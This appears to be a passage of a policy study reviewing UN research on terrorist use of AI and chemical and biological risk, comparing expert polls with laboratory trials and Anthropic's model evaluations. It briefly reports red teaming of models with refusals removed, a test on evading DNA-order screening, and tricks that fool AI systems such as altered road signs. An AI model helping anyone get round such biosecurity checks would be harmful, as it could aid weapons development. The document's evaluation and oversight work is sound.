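
The result is less striking than it looks because the published question has no time limit and covers everything from a fake profile picture to an armed drone. People who had agreed to review a report on terrorists and AI were also unlikely to call the idea far-fetched. The participants came from bodies including Europol, NATO, the Russian foreign ministry and several British universities, but none of the organisations listed works mainly on CBRN weapons. Three of them (Trend Micro, Malwarebytes and Link11) sell protection against cyberattacks. UNICRI and UNCCT themselves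 warn, citing the researcher Renske van der Veer, that private firms may have an interest in keeping such discussions alarming.

### Why a 2021 report made news in 2025

*Algorithms and Terrorism* came out in 2021, probably in June. It has a 2021 copyright notice, and UNICRI and UNCCT dated it June 2021 when they cited it in a later study. The Global Center on Cooperative Security, a non-profit, also cites a copy from a folder labelled "2021-06" on UNICRI's website.

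On 27 June 2025 the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* presented the report as new and dated it to May 2025, although Fox News had covered it by September 2024. In *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely', calls for urgent action*, Koithara also attributes to the two UN bodies a call for tighter regulation of open-source AI platforms, but their recommendations do not include this.

UNICRI's website may have caused the confusion. In 2026, one of its lists showed the date 27 August 2026 beside the report and another showed 21 October 2026. The site probably fills in the current date when an entry has none, so a visitor in May 2025 could well have seen a date in that month.

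The mistake matters because readers in 2025 would naturally have taken the poll as a judgement on ChatGPT and its competitors, but the experts had answered almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Sixteen possible uses

UNICRI and UNCCT describe 16 ways in which terrorists might use AI, which they group by purpose.

| Purpose | Possible uses | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Overloading websites, malware, ransomware, guessing passwords, passing tests meant to block bots, encryption and decryption | In a 2017 study, a neural network cracked 27 per cent of a set of LinkedIn passwords |
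| Physical attacks | Self-driving vehicles, drones with facial recognition, biological weapons aimed at genetic groups | In 2016, Islamic State showed off a remote-controlled car with mannequins inside |
| Fundraising | Faked voices, cryptocurrency trading | In 2019, a caller with a cloned voice asked the head of a British firm for $244,000 |
| Propaganda | Deepfakes and other manipulated content | Researchers worried that OpenAI's GPT-3 model could write recruitment material |
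| Other operations | Surveillance, fake identities, doctored passport photos, online manipulation | In 2019, a LinkedIn profile with an AI-generated face was connected to American officials |

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and ordinary crime. The examples involving terrorists show an interest in new technology more clearly than in AI. For example, a person steered Islamic State's car remotely. In March 2020, a supporter of the group shared a video about facial recognition. UNICRI and UNCCT treat this as a sign that terrorists were following the technology, but the video claimed that facial recognition would help the authorities catch terrorists, so he may have wanted to warn others rather than suggest a weapon.

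Drones are the strongest example. Islamic State had flown them since about 2016, and first used them successfully less than a year after showing interest. UNICRI and UNCCT count drones as "AI-related" because AI could make them more autonomous, but acknowledge that terrorists' drones still depended heavily on human pilots. Islamic State's use of drones shows how quickly a group can adopt a cheap product that works, but it is weaker evidence about whether a group could build an AI system of its own.

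UNICRI and UNCCT acknowledge that the list is speculative and does not indicate how likely each use is. They argue that without evidence, speculation is the only way to prepare. This is a reasonable argument for thinking about a threat, but it doesn't help a police force decide which of the 16 uses to spend money on.

### Biological and other CBRN weapons

UNICRI and UNCCT give CBRN weapons very little space. The main passage, just over a page long, is about pathogens that someone might design to harm particular genetic groups. UNICRI and UNCCT worry that researchers share genetic data widely and with little regulation, and that malicious people could train AI models on it. They add that scientists do not know how to target such groups, that the technical hurdles are substantial, and that an attempt would take advanced skills and specialised equipment.

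This was an odd example to choose, because a weapon that even experts did not know how to make is a poor guide to what terrorists might do. UNICRI and UNCCT did not ask whether AI could help a beginner with something less ambitious, which became the main question once chatbots improved. In 2021, they saw language models mainly as a way to write propaganda or impersonate people, and noted that chatbots did best at narrow, repetitive work such as customer service. That view was fair at the time, but it means the report barely covers the AI risk that now worries biosecurity experts most.

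The other references are brief. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had earlier bought two remote-controlled aircraft with spraying equipment but never used them. Experts at the 2021 meeting said that biological and nuclear facilities, among others, were coming to depend on AI, which could expose them to new kinds of cyberattack. UNIDIR's study of cyberattacks on laboratories later examined part of this problem in much more detail. UNICRI and UNCCT do not discuss nuclear weapons, or whether AI could help someone produce chemical weapons.

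### The three scenarios

To help officials picture the threat, UNICRI and UNCCT wrote three stories about invented terrorist groups. The experts rated each story's likelihood from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

- **Doctored passports, 3.8.** An extremist group buys passports from hackers who use AI to blend two people's faces into one photograph. Its members can then cross borders unnoticed, and they plan to escape this way after a series of bombings.
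- **An attack on a vaccine programme, 3.1.** A group breaks into a hospital's network during a pandemic and secretly spoils its vaccines. It then releases a faked recording in which the prime minister seems to admit that the vaccine doesn't work.
- **A drone attack, 2.8.** Five small drones find a well-known critic of a terrorist group by facial recognition and kill him with explosives.

The experts gave the highest rating to the passport scenario, in which AI plays the smallest part. The passports make travel easier, but the group buys the AI service from someone else and attacks with ordinary bombs. The experts gave the drone attack the lowest rating. Physical attacks also ranked last when UNODA and SIPRI later asked a different group of experts about their concerns.

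The rating for the vaccine story seems too high. The group has to get into a camera network, identify a suitable employee, guess her password, decrypt documents, tamper with freezers unnoticed and produce a convincing fake. If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, which is generous, the whole plan would work about a quarter of the time. The experts may have been rating this general kind of attack rather than the exact plot.

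The step in which the group uses an AI tool to unlock the encrypted documents has little support. The research that UNICRI and UNCCT cite on AI and encryption is about hiding messages, and it doesn't show that AI can break the encryption a hospital uses. In one experiment, two neural networks learned to exchange messages that a third couldn't read.

None of the stories involves a CBRN weapon. The vaccine story comes closest because it involves a disease and public fear of a medical product. Its most believable part is the faked recording, which a group could use to cause a good deal of harm without tampering with any freezers.

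### How serious was the threat?

UNICRI and UNCCT assess the threat as a combination of intention and capability, and find the evidence on both inconclusive.

To assess terrorists' intention to use AI, UNICRI's 2021 study uses criteria from the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who argues that terrorists and similar groups look for weapons that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and effective. AI did not clearly meet these criteria in 2021. It often failed, and one estimate was that 87 per cent of companies' data science projects never went into use. Guns and explosives are more dependable. But Cronin also thinks such groups like technology that has many uses and makes other weapons more effective, and AI fits that description much better.

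They judged that groups such as Islamic State lacked the skill to develop AI themselves. Its hackers mostly ran programs that other people had written. But such groups can also buy access to AI. In 2020, a Russian activist paid about $200 to someone advertising access to Moscow's facial recognition system and received a detailed record of her own movements. A terrorist looking for a target could do the same.

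The two bodies concluded that terrorist use of AI was "certainly not a developed threat", but advised governments to err on the side of caution. They cited the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had criticised a failure of imagination. That criticism is a good reason to consider unusual attacks, but it could also justify preparing for almost anything, because nobody can show that an imagined attack will never happen.

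UNICRI's report on terrorist use of AI suggested that terrorists might find it easier to attack other people's AI systems than to use their own. Hackers had put a strip of tape on a speed limit sign and tricked two Teslas into accelerating to 85 miles an hour. A German artist had carried 99 phones through Berlin and made Google Maps report a traffic jam. Such tricks need little money, and the artist's required no hacking. The point about attacking AI systems may be the report's most useful one for CBRN security. A nuclear plant or laboratory that relied on AI to spot intruders, for instance, would need to test whether someone could fool the software.

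UNICRI and UNCCT grouped their recommendations under six headings, in no order of priority. They recommended that governments and researchers monitor how terrorists adopt AI, study attacks on AI systems, review the law and explore certification to make systems more secure. They also wanted to reach students and researchers applying for grants while a technology is still at an early stage, which UNODA and SIPRI later tried to do with their workshops. They asked people not to exaggerate the threat, though some headlines in 2025 exaggerated it.

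The only recommendation that bears directly on biological risk is to explore how AI combines with other technologies, including biotechnology. Like most of the others, it has no deadline and isn't assigned to anyone.

### What terrorists have done with AI since

The best-known cases since 2021 are simpler than the scenarios. After Islamic State attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, its supporters circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, the *Washington Post* reported. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who had blown up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in planning the explosion. In June 2025, American authorities said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. The FBI called the Palm Springs bombing terrorism but described the Las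 Vegas explosion as essentially a suicide.

Koithara's statement in late June 2025 that no confirmed cases had emerged was therefore already out of date, though it would have been accurate in 2021.

UNICRI and UNCCT were right about propaganda and that terrorists would use other people's products instead of building their own. They did not foresee that an attacker would simply ask a general-purpose chatbot for information. The three stories feature hackers and organised groups with several specialised tools, whereas the two American bombers used a consumer service. Police forces that prepared only for sophisticated plots would have been unprepared for such attackers.

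The only person who died in each case was the man responsible. The cases show that violent people consult chatbots, but it is unclear how much the chatbots helped. People have built bombs from books and websites for decades, and both men might have done the same without AI.

None of these cases involved a CBRN weapon. The scientists who met in Trieste in February 2024 for the InterAcademy Partnership's trial also knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. The public record is probably incomplete, because the police learn what someone asked a chatbot only if they investigate that person and can recover the conversation. Still, terrorists so far seem to have used AI to support familiar methods, as they did in the passport story.

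Criminals have since used Claude for data theft and extortion. A terrorist group with the same skills could try something similar against a hospital, so the intrusion in the vaccine scenario is more plausible now than it was in 2021.

### Using AI against terrorists online

UNICRI and UNCCT also looked at how police could use AI. Their *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Japan funded, is an introduction for police and counter-terrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia. UNICRI lists it under 30 June 2021.

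They again relied mainly on published sources, but also interviewed experts from bodies such as London's Metropolitan Police and the German federal criminal police, and held an online meeting in March 2021. They found little public information about the existing capabilities of agencies in the region. In a separate survey of 50 police representatives from around the world, half rated their organisation's knowledge of AI as rudimentary and a fifth rated it as advanced.

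UNICRI and UNCCT consider six uses of AI in countering terrorism: predicting terrorist activity, spotting signs of radicalisation, detecting false information, removing terrorist content, answering extremist messages and sorting large amounts of evidence. They then describe so many problems that the first two look hard to justify.

One problem is a lack of suitable data. The Global Terrorism Database records more than 200,000 incidents since 1970, but it describes attacks, while a program that identifies future attackers would need data on how such people behaved beforehand and how they differed from everyone else. Paths to terrorism also vary widely from person to person, so the program may find no reliable pattern.

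Another is that every such program makes two kinds of mistake, and reducing one increases the other. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million are planning violence. On a strict setting, the software might find 50 of them and wrongly flag 1,000 others. On a looser setting, it might find 90 but flag 20,000 innocent people. Which setting is better depends on what happens to the people flagged, so a purely technical rule can't settle it. A second look at a file the police lawfully hold does much less harm than an arrest.

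Language differences cause further errors. People in Asia speak about 2,300 languages by one estimate, but developers have concentrated on a handful of major ones. Before the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, hateful posts got past Facebook's automated checks because the software could not interpret the cultural context.

The study is strongest on human rights. UNICRI and UNCCT note that a government may limit what people say or do if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate, but may never interfere with what they think. A program that treats someone's browsing as evidence of dangerous thoughts comes close to such interference. They accept that software may help officers analyse lawfully collected data, but they think monitoring social media in real time for leads intrudes too far on the privacy of mostly innocent people for human rights law to allow it. They also warn that some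 governments use terrorism laws against journalists, activists and critics.

UNICRI and UNCCT advise agencies to assess a tool's effect on human rights before using it and to keep reviewing that effect afterwards. They also say that a trained person should make the final decision and that the agency should be able to explain how the system reached its result. The advice is sound, but the governments most likely to abuse these tools are the least likely to follow it, and UNICRI and UNCCT cannot enforce it.

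None of the six uses is specific to CBRN weapons, but the cautions suggest where AI could help with less risk to people's rights. The IBBIS software, for instance, checks synthetic DNA orders without having to infer what the customer believes. A false alarm may delay a scientist's work for a few days, which is much easier to correct than wrongly listing someone as a suspected extremist.

### UNICRI's CBRN programme

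UNICRI's CBRN work is more practical than its research on AI and consists largely of training, exercises and legal help. Much of it takes place within the EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence, which the European Union launched in 2010 and funds. The centres are mainly a network of officials. UNICRI helps partner countries bring together the ministries and agencies responsible for preventing or responding to an incident, identify gaps in their preparations and write national action plans.

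These countries need a shared plan because a single incident can involve many agencies. If people fell ill near a port, for example, doctors would treat them, customs officers might have records of a suspicious shipment, and the police would need to preserve evidence without being poisoned. UNICRI has helped test such plans in an exercise across Central Asia, Mongolia and Pakistan, and worked on cooperation between agencies in Zambia in February 2025. In April 2026, it invited private companies to express interest in the EU initiative. This could bring in firms that build AI tools for detection, though the title of the call doesn't mention AI.

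UNICRI's work on nuclear trafficking entered a new phase in March 2021, when it began cooperating with Canada against radiological and nuclear smuggling in South-East Asia. UNICRI delivered its third practical training on special operations against such trafficking in July 2026 and also offers a course on the subject. This work is probably more useful against nuclear terrorism than anything the police could do about chatbots, because getting the material is the hardest step.

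UNICRI also helps prosecutors. Chemical and biological cases are difficult because many of the materials have legal uses, so it may not be enough to prove that a suspect had them. The prosecutor may also have to prove intent, often with evidence that is dangerous to handle. UNICRI has produced a training package on building such cases, and in July 2026 it ran an exercise called THEMIS for Ukrainian investigators and prosecutors. It has also worked with Ukraine on making CBRN-related acts criminal offences, because even an excellent investigation might not lead to a conviction without such a law.

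In 2023, UNICRI also published a study of how people finance the spread of CBRN weapons in South-East Asia, and in 2024 it published recommendations on chemical terrorism for Indonesia. Its handbook on CBRN disinformation came out in January 2023, with a Ukrainian version that September. In December 2024, UNICRI ran training on biological disinformation, and in November 2025 it worked on how governments in different regions communicate during chemical and biological incidents.

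### AI and CBRN rarely meet

UNICRI's public work on terrorist use of AI seldom overlaps with its CBRN programme. The first pages of its lists on CBRN risk mitigation and CBRN together have 20 entries, and none has AI in its title. An instructor may well discuss AI in a course on investigations, but if AI were a major part of the programme, it would probably appear in at least one title.

UNICRI's AI work has covered other subjects. Its recent publications include a study of public trust in police use of AI and a guide for South-East Asia on terrorist use of the internet. It trains investigators to use AI in child abuse cases, and planned a winter school on AI, ethics and human rights for 14–18 December 2026. It lists new technology, terrorism, and threat response and risk mitigation as separate priorities. A small sign of a connection between its AI and CBRN work is a January 2024 call on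 its AI and robotics page for contributions to a journal on Security Council resolution 1540, which is about keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists.

The separation is understandable. Donors usually pay for particular projects, and a customs officer who needs to recognise a radioactive source has little need to understand neural networks. Most officials who deal with CBRN incidents would also gain more from better equipment and practice than from advice about chatbots. But three parts of the CBRN programme already deal with problems that AI could make worse or help to solve.

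Disinformation is the most obvious example. A faked video of a health minister announcing a chemical leak could make people flee a city even if there were no leak. The vaccine scenario included such a recording, and tools for faking voices and faces have improved a great deal since UNICRI and UNCCT wrote it. Trainers could add AI-generated examples to their courses and have officials practise issuing a correction that the public would believe.

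UNICRI and UNCCT note that AI can pick out suspicious transactions in cases of terrorist financing. Financial investigators might use the same approach to find a network of companies buying sensitive equipment. Here too, a person would have to check each result, because most buyers of such equipment have a legitimate purpose.

The third is criminal evidence. If a suspect had asked a chatbot about toxic substances, the conversation could help a prosecutor prove intent or help the defence show that the suspect was only curious. The police would need to know which company held the record, how long the company would keep it and how to request it lawfully. UNICRI and UNCCT found in 2021 that social media companies had sometimes deleted terrorist content that investigators needed. AI companies could easily create the same problem by closing an account and erasing its history.

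UNICRI could try this in its next exercise for prosecutors. The organisers would give them a fictional poisoning case in which some of the evidence is a chatbot conversation, and invite an AI company to respond to the prosecutors' request for records.

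## How the UN studies compare with laboratory trials and model tests

UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI have studied AI and CBRN weapons mainly by reading, consulting experts and imagining what could go wrong. In their main projects, they did not test what AI models can do or run experiments to see whether a model helps someone do harm.

| Method | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desk research | UNODA's yearly science reports; bin Nasser on the Middle East | Surveys of what AI might do |
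| Interviews | Puscas's risk taxonomy | The views of seven experts, alongside published research |
| Meetings | UNODA and SIPRI's 24 events; RAISE | Lists of concerns and recommendations |
| Polls | UNODA and SIPRI; UNICRI and UNCCT | At most a few dozen answers to a question |
| Scenarios | UNICRI and UNCCT's three stories; Puscas's false alarms | Possible chains of events |
| Search of a legal database | Mazeaud and Kastelic on cyberattacks | Relevant rules in 20 of 187 states |

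The database search measured only governments' rules. Puscas cites the 2022 experiment on toxic molecules, as do Boulanin and colleagues, but scientists outside the UN ran it.

A good experiment needs a laboratory and dozens of paid volunteers for weeks, so a small institute can reasonably leave experiments to others. It can still use their results, and quite a few are now available.

### A trial with 153 beginners

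*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of chatbot use by beginners in a biology laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

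The participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

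The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The measured uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The smaller results look better for the chatbots. About 69 per cent of the chatbot group managed to grow cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant. The chatbot group also grew cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

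Chatbots were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show good technique.

### What the trial leaves open

Few people finished in either group, so the trial could have missed a real effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots make success less likely, to 2.62.

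A modest 1.4-fold benefit at each of five independent steps could still compound to more than fivefold. The trial didn't test this, because participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project.

The students also had a working laboratory. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and avoid attention, but Hong and colleagues left these steps out. The students had no wish to harm anyone and did not have years to practise.

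The other problem is that the trial used older models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the newest they used came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced models. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, argues for repeating such studies regularly because users' skills change as well as the models. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

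### How well did experts predict the result?

In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the chatbot group would complete the trial's central tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the expected gain of 15 percentage points did not appear.

Hong and colleagues underestimated how well beginners would grow cells. Scientists usually learn this skill from a mentor, and it depends on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so the researchers thought beginners would probably fail. More than half of the internet group succeeded. This counts against the view that hands-on skill is a firm barrier, just as the study's main result counts against the expectation that chatbots would transform beginners' work.

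One trial is a small sample of experts' forecasting ability. But it directly tests the method that the UN bodies use most, and the experts did badly at predicting the size of the effect. Participants in the UN polls rated their concern or gave a general likelihood, so nobody can check whether they were right.

### What Anthropic reports about newer models

Among developers, Anthropic has published particularly detailed results for its 2026 models. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon, and a central question is whether the model could replace scarce experts or greatly speed up their work.

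Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described in September 2026, in several ways:

- **Expert red teaming.** Specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.
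- **A defensive exercise.** Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of general microbiologists.
- **Automated tests.** On a set of virology questions that included images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.22.

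These results are more alarming than the trial's, partly because of who the users were. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made calculation errors as large as a factor of ten and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model often caught such mistakes, while others carried them forward. Even with scientific training, Anthropic's science fellows produced only marginally feasible plans when they tried to design a new weapon with the model's help. A beginner would presumably catch fewer errors than they did.

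Much of this testing also relies on expert opinion. Seven of nine participants in the crop exercise rated the task impossible without the model, but no comparison group attempted it without one. These opinions are still better evidence about a model than a general poll, because the experts had just spent hours using that model and scored it against a written scale. Even so, the chemists' ratings differed widely.

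Automated tests give precise scores, but these may not mean much in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to retire a test on evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, because it doubts that a good score shows that a design would work. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by the independent tester SecureBio, models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on work that called for creativity.

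### Which thresholds have the models crossed?

Anthropic made at least four judgements about its models between June and November 2026. In June, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 as well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, partly because Opus 5.5 kept several weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

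In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results. Participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Of 16 people working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 believed they could not have finished in time without the model.

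Mowshowitz, who comments regularly on new AI models, agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed it. He also doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first complaint is easier to address, since a company can name the decisive score in advance. It then can't adjust that score after seeing how a profitable model performed.

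The threshold for developing novel chemical and biological weapons has also changed, with an updated version in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). "Not crossed" may therefore mean something slightly different in November than in June. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments.

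The CB-1 judgement implies that a model could help people with only basic training. This may appear to contradict Hong and colleagues, but Anthropic was judging models released about a year later, and it treats a model as having these capabilities when the evidence suggests that it may. It concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the lower threshold. That is a sensible basis for adding safeguards, but it does not prove that beginners can now build weapons.

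Most users do not get the version the experts tested. Red teams generally used a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations have to apply for Mythos, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong biology safeguards. The test results therefore indicate what an attacker might gain if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model.

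### Government tests

A government institute has less reason than a company to play down a model's dangers. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60 per cent. They were also up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, the institute reported.

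The institute also found that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute's internal studies found that novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help.

The finding about plans is more consistent with the American trial than it first appears. Writing a workable plan is an early step, and Hong and colleagues also found that chatbots helped most people get further through the steps before the final result. Uplift depends on how many more people succeed with AI than without it. Five people in the American trial completed the central tasks without a chatbot, so the claim about hard laboratory tasks is weaker evidence of uplift than it sounds.

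These results are for 2025 models, so they can't show whether Anthropic's judgements about its 2026 models are right. For the newer models, governments still depend heavily on what developers choose to publish about chemical and biological risk.

### Evidence from real use

Companies can also examine their users' requests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several attempts to use Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. In one case, a user asked for help with a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

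The people in these cases were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic could not determine whether their research had a legitimate purpose, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. Some legitimate researchers study how viruses might become more dangerous. A terrorist would be unlikely to apply for a grant, but a state weapons programme might well use ordinary research funding as cover.

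The cases are therefore evidence that trained people ask for risky help, but not that anyone used AI to build a weapon. They also include only what Anthropic noticed. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no record with the developer.

### A similar study outside the UN

The UN bodies could get more from their methods than they have so far. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, also relied on published research and expert opinion, gathered over a year through a literature review, interviews with specialists, a survey of about 150 questions and a workshop. An American defence agency paid for the work.

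Bajema and Zarka's survey was much more specific than the UN polls. It separated nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and asked about each stage, from early research to delivery. Most core questions received 29 to 53 answers on biological weapons, 20 to 42 on nuclear weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons.

The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", helping people who already have skills and money more than beginners. For biological weapons, the study found the greatest uplift among state programmes and mid-level groups, such as scientists who know biology but not how to make a weapon. The experts thought AI would be most useful for early design work, and that keeping living agents stable and effective would remain difficult. For nuclear weapons, material was still the main obstacle. The experts considered disinformation and help with planning an attack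 the most immediate dangers across all three kinds of weapon.

Bajema and Zarka also examined intent, which laboratory tests don't measure. They argue that other researchers pay too much attention to what AI makes possible and too little to who would want to use it. Most attackers stick to methods they know, and a group considering a biological weapon has easier alternatives. Even a state may struggle to use AI well, because its weapons scientists and AI specialists often work in different institutions.

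Most of the report's respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured experts who advise governments, so the group may share some assumptions. The published overview mostly describes the answers with phrases such as "most respondents" instead of percentages. Readers learn that AI could speed up a task, but not whether it would save a week or a year. Bajema and Zarka recommend frequent tests of a wide range of models to measure uplift, which suggests they saw the same gap.

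Other kinds of evidence also support the conclusion about trained people. In Anthropic's crop exercise, general biologists with AI nearly matched specialists, and the users Anthropic blocked were scientists. This evidence is not conclusive, but the evidence is now stronger for people who already know some biology than for beginners, who have dominated the public discussion.

### What each method can show

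| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | How a model's answers compare with those of experts | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| Expert red teaming | Where a particular model helps or misleads a specialist | How much other people would gain |
| Randomized trial | The average effect on people's work, with a margin of error | Attackers' behaviour, whole projects and newer models |
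| Monitoring of real use | What people ask a model to do | Their purpose, and any use that the company misses |
| Consultation or poll | Who might want a weapon and what else they would need | The size of AI's effect |
| Scenario | How several failures could combine | How likely the combination is |

A government needs both kinds of evidence because the danger depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose experts think that between 2 and 20 groups will seriously attempt a biological attack in the next decade, a tenfold range. The trial's range for a chatbot's effect on one task, from 0.74 to 2.62, is less than fourfold. Better laboratory trials would not remove the larger uncertainty, which is about people's intentions.

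The methods also go out of date at different rates. Biosecurity experts' knowledge of why past weapons programmes struggled may remain useful for decades. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Automated tests are much faster, which is one reason companies use them so often despite their weaker connection to laboratory work.

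### Would current results change the UN's conclusions?

The UN publications make little use of test results. UNODA's 2025 science report cites two studies, by OpenAI and RAND. Hong and colleagues class both as studies of planning and finding information, so neither tested laboratory work. Boulanin and colleagues describe companies' testing methods but give no measure of uplift. UNICRI and UNCCT wrote their main report on terrorism before ChatGPT existed.

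Some of this was unavoidable, because Boulanin and colleagues published three months before the results of the American trial came out, and UNODA's survey appeared while the trial's participants were still working in the laboratory. Future UN reports will be able to take those results into account.

UNODA and UNIDIR warn that AI could reduce the expertise needed and make hazardous designs easier to access, and they treat access as the main issue. Given current results, they could now distinguish between beginners and trained scientists. Beginners showed no significant gain in completing the work in the largest laboratory trial, while trained scientists seem better able to use a model's help and catch its mistakes. A government that accepted this distinction might put more effort into checking who gets access to the most capable models in biology, and less into general warnings about chatbots.

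The results also strengthen the case for frequent scientific advice under the BWC. Anthropic made its four judgements in about five months, so even the yearly reports planned for the new science body would miss changes that fast. The body's small committee could issue a short update whenever a major trial or government test is published.

Other UN conclusions, such as the case for modest precautions by developers, would barely change. Police would still have to find people with violent intentions. The nuclear work would also stay much the same, because biology tests don't show how an officer would respond to a false missile warning.

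The UN bodies could improve their consultations without running a laboratory. UNODA or UNIDIR could ask the experts at its next meeting to predict the result of a planned trial, for example how many of 100 beginners will complete a harmless task with a current model and how many without one. In later consultations, the organisers could give more weight to the experts whose predictions were closest to the results.

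## Who pays for the research and who reads it

UNIDIR depends mostly on voluntary contributions and UNICRI depends on them entirely, so even modest improvements to this research would need a donor. UNODA has its own section of the UN's regular budget but relied on the EU to fund its work on civilian AI.

### UNIDIR's donors

UNIDIR reported revenue of $12.7 million for 2025, down from $14.3 million in 2024. It spent $13.6 million and covered the difference with money left over from earlier years. It counted 44 donors, the second-highest number in its history. The table lists the six largest donors, along with Microsoft and the permanent members of the Security Council.

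| Donor | Contribution in 2025 | Share of voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $2,026,287 | 18% |
| Germany | $1,966,585 | 18% |
| Switzerland | $952,639 | 9% |
| Norway | $930,462 | 8% |
| Italy | $920,408 | 8% |
| Canada | $751,949 | 7% |
| United Kingdom | $388,085 | 4% |
| Microsoft | $250,000 | 2% |
| France | $201,266 | 2% |
| United States | $149,589 | 1% |
| Russia | $100,000 | 1% |
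| China | $20,000 | 0.2% |

About half of UNIDIR's donors gave $20,000 or less, and Cameroon gave $620. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council contributed for the fourth year in a row, but together they gave only about $860,000. UNIDIR refunded $299,830 to the United States, twice what it received from the country that year.

The small gifts matter more politically than financially. China's $20,000 would pay for very little research, but having given it, Chinese diplomats will find it harder to dismiss UNIDIR as a Western institute. UNIDIR could still be called Western because the EU and Western governments provided about nine-tenths of the voluntary money. Microsoft, UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, gave more than any permanent member of the Security Council except the United Kingdom.

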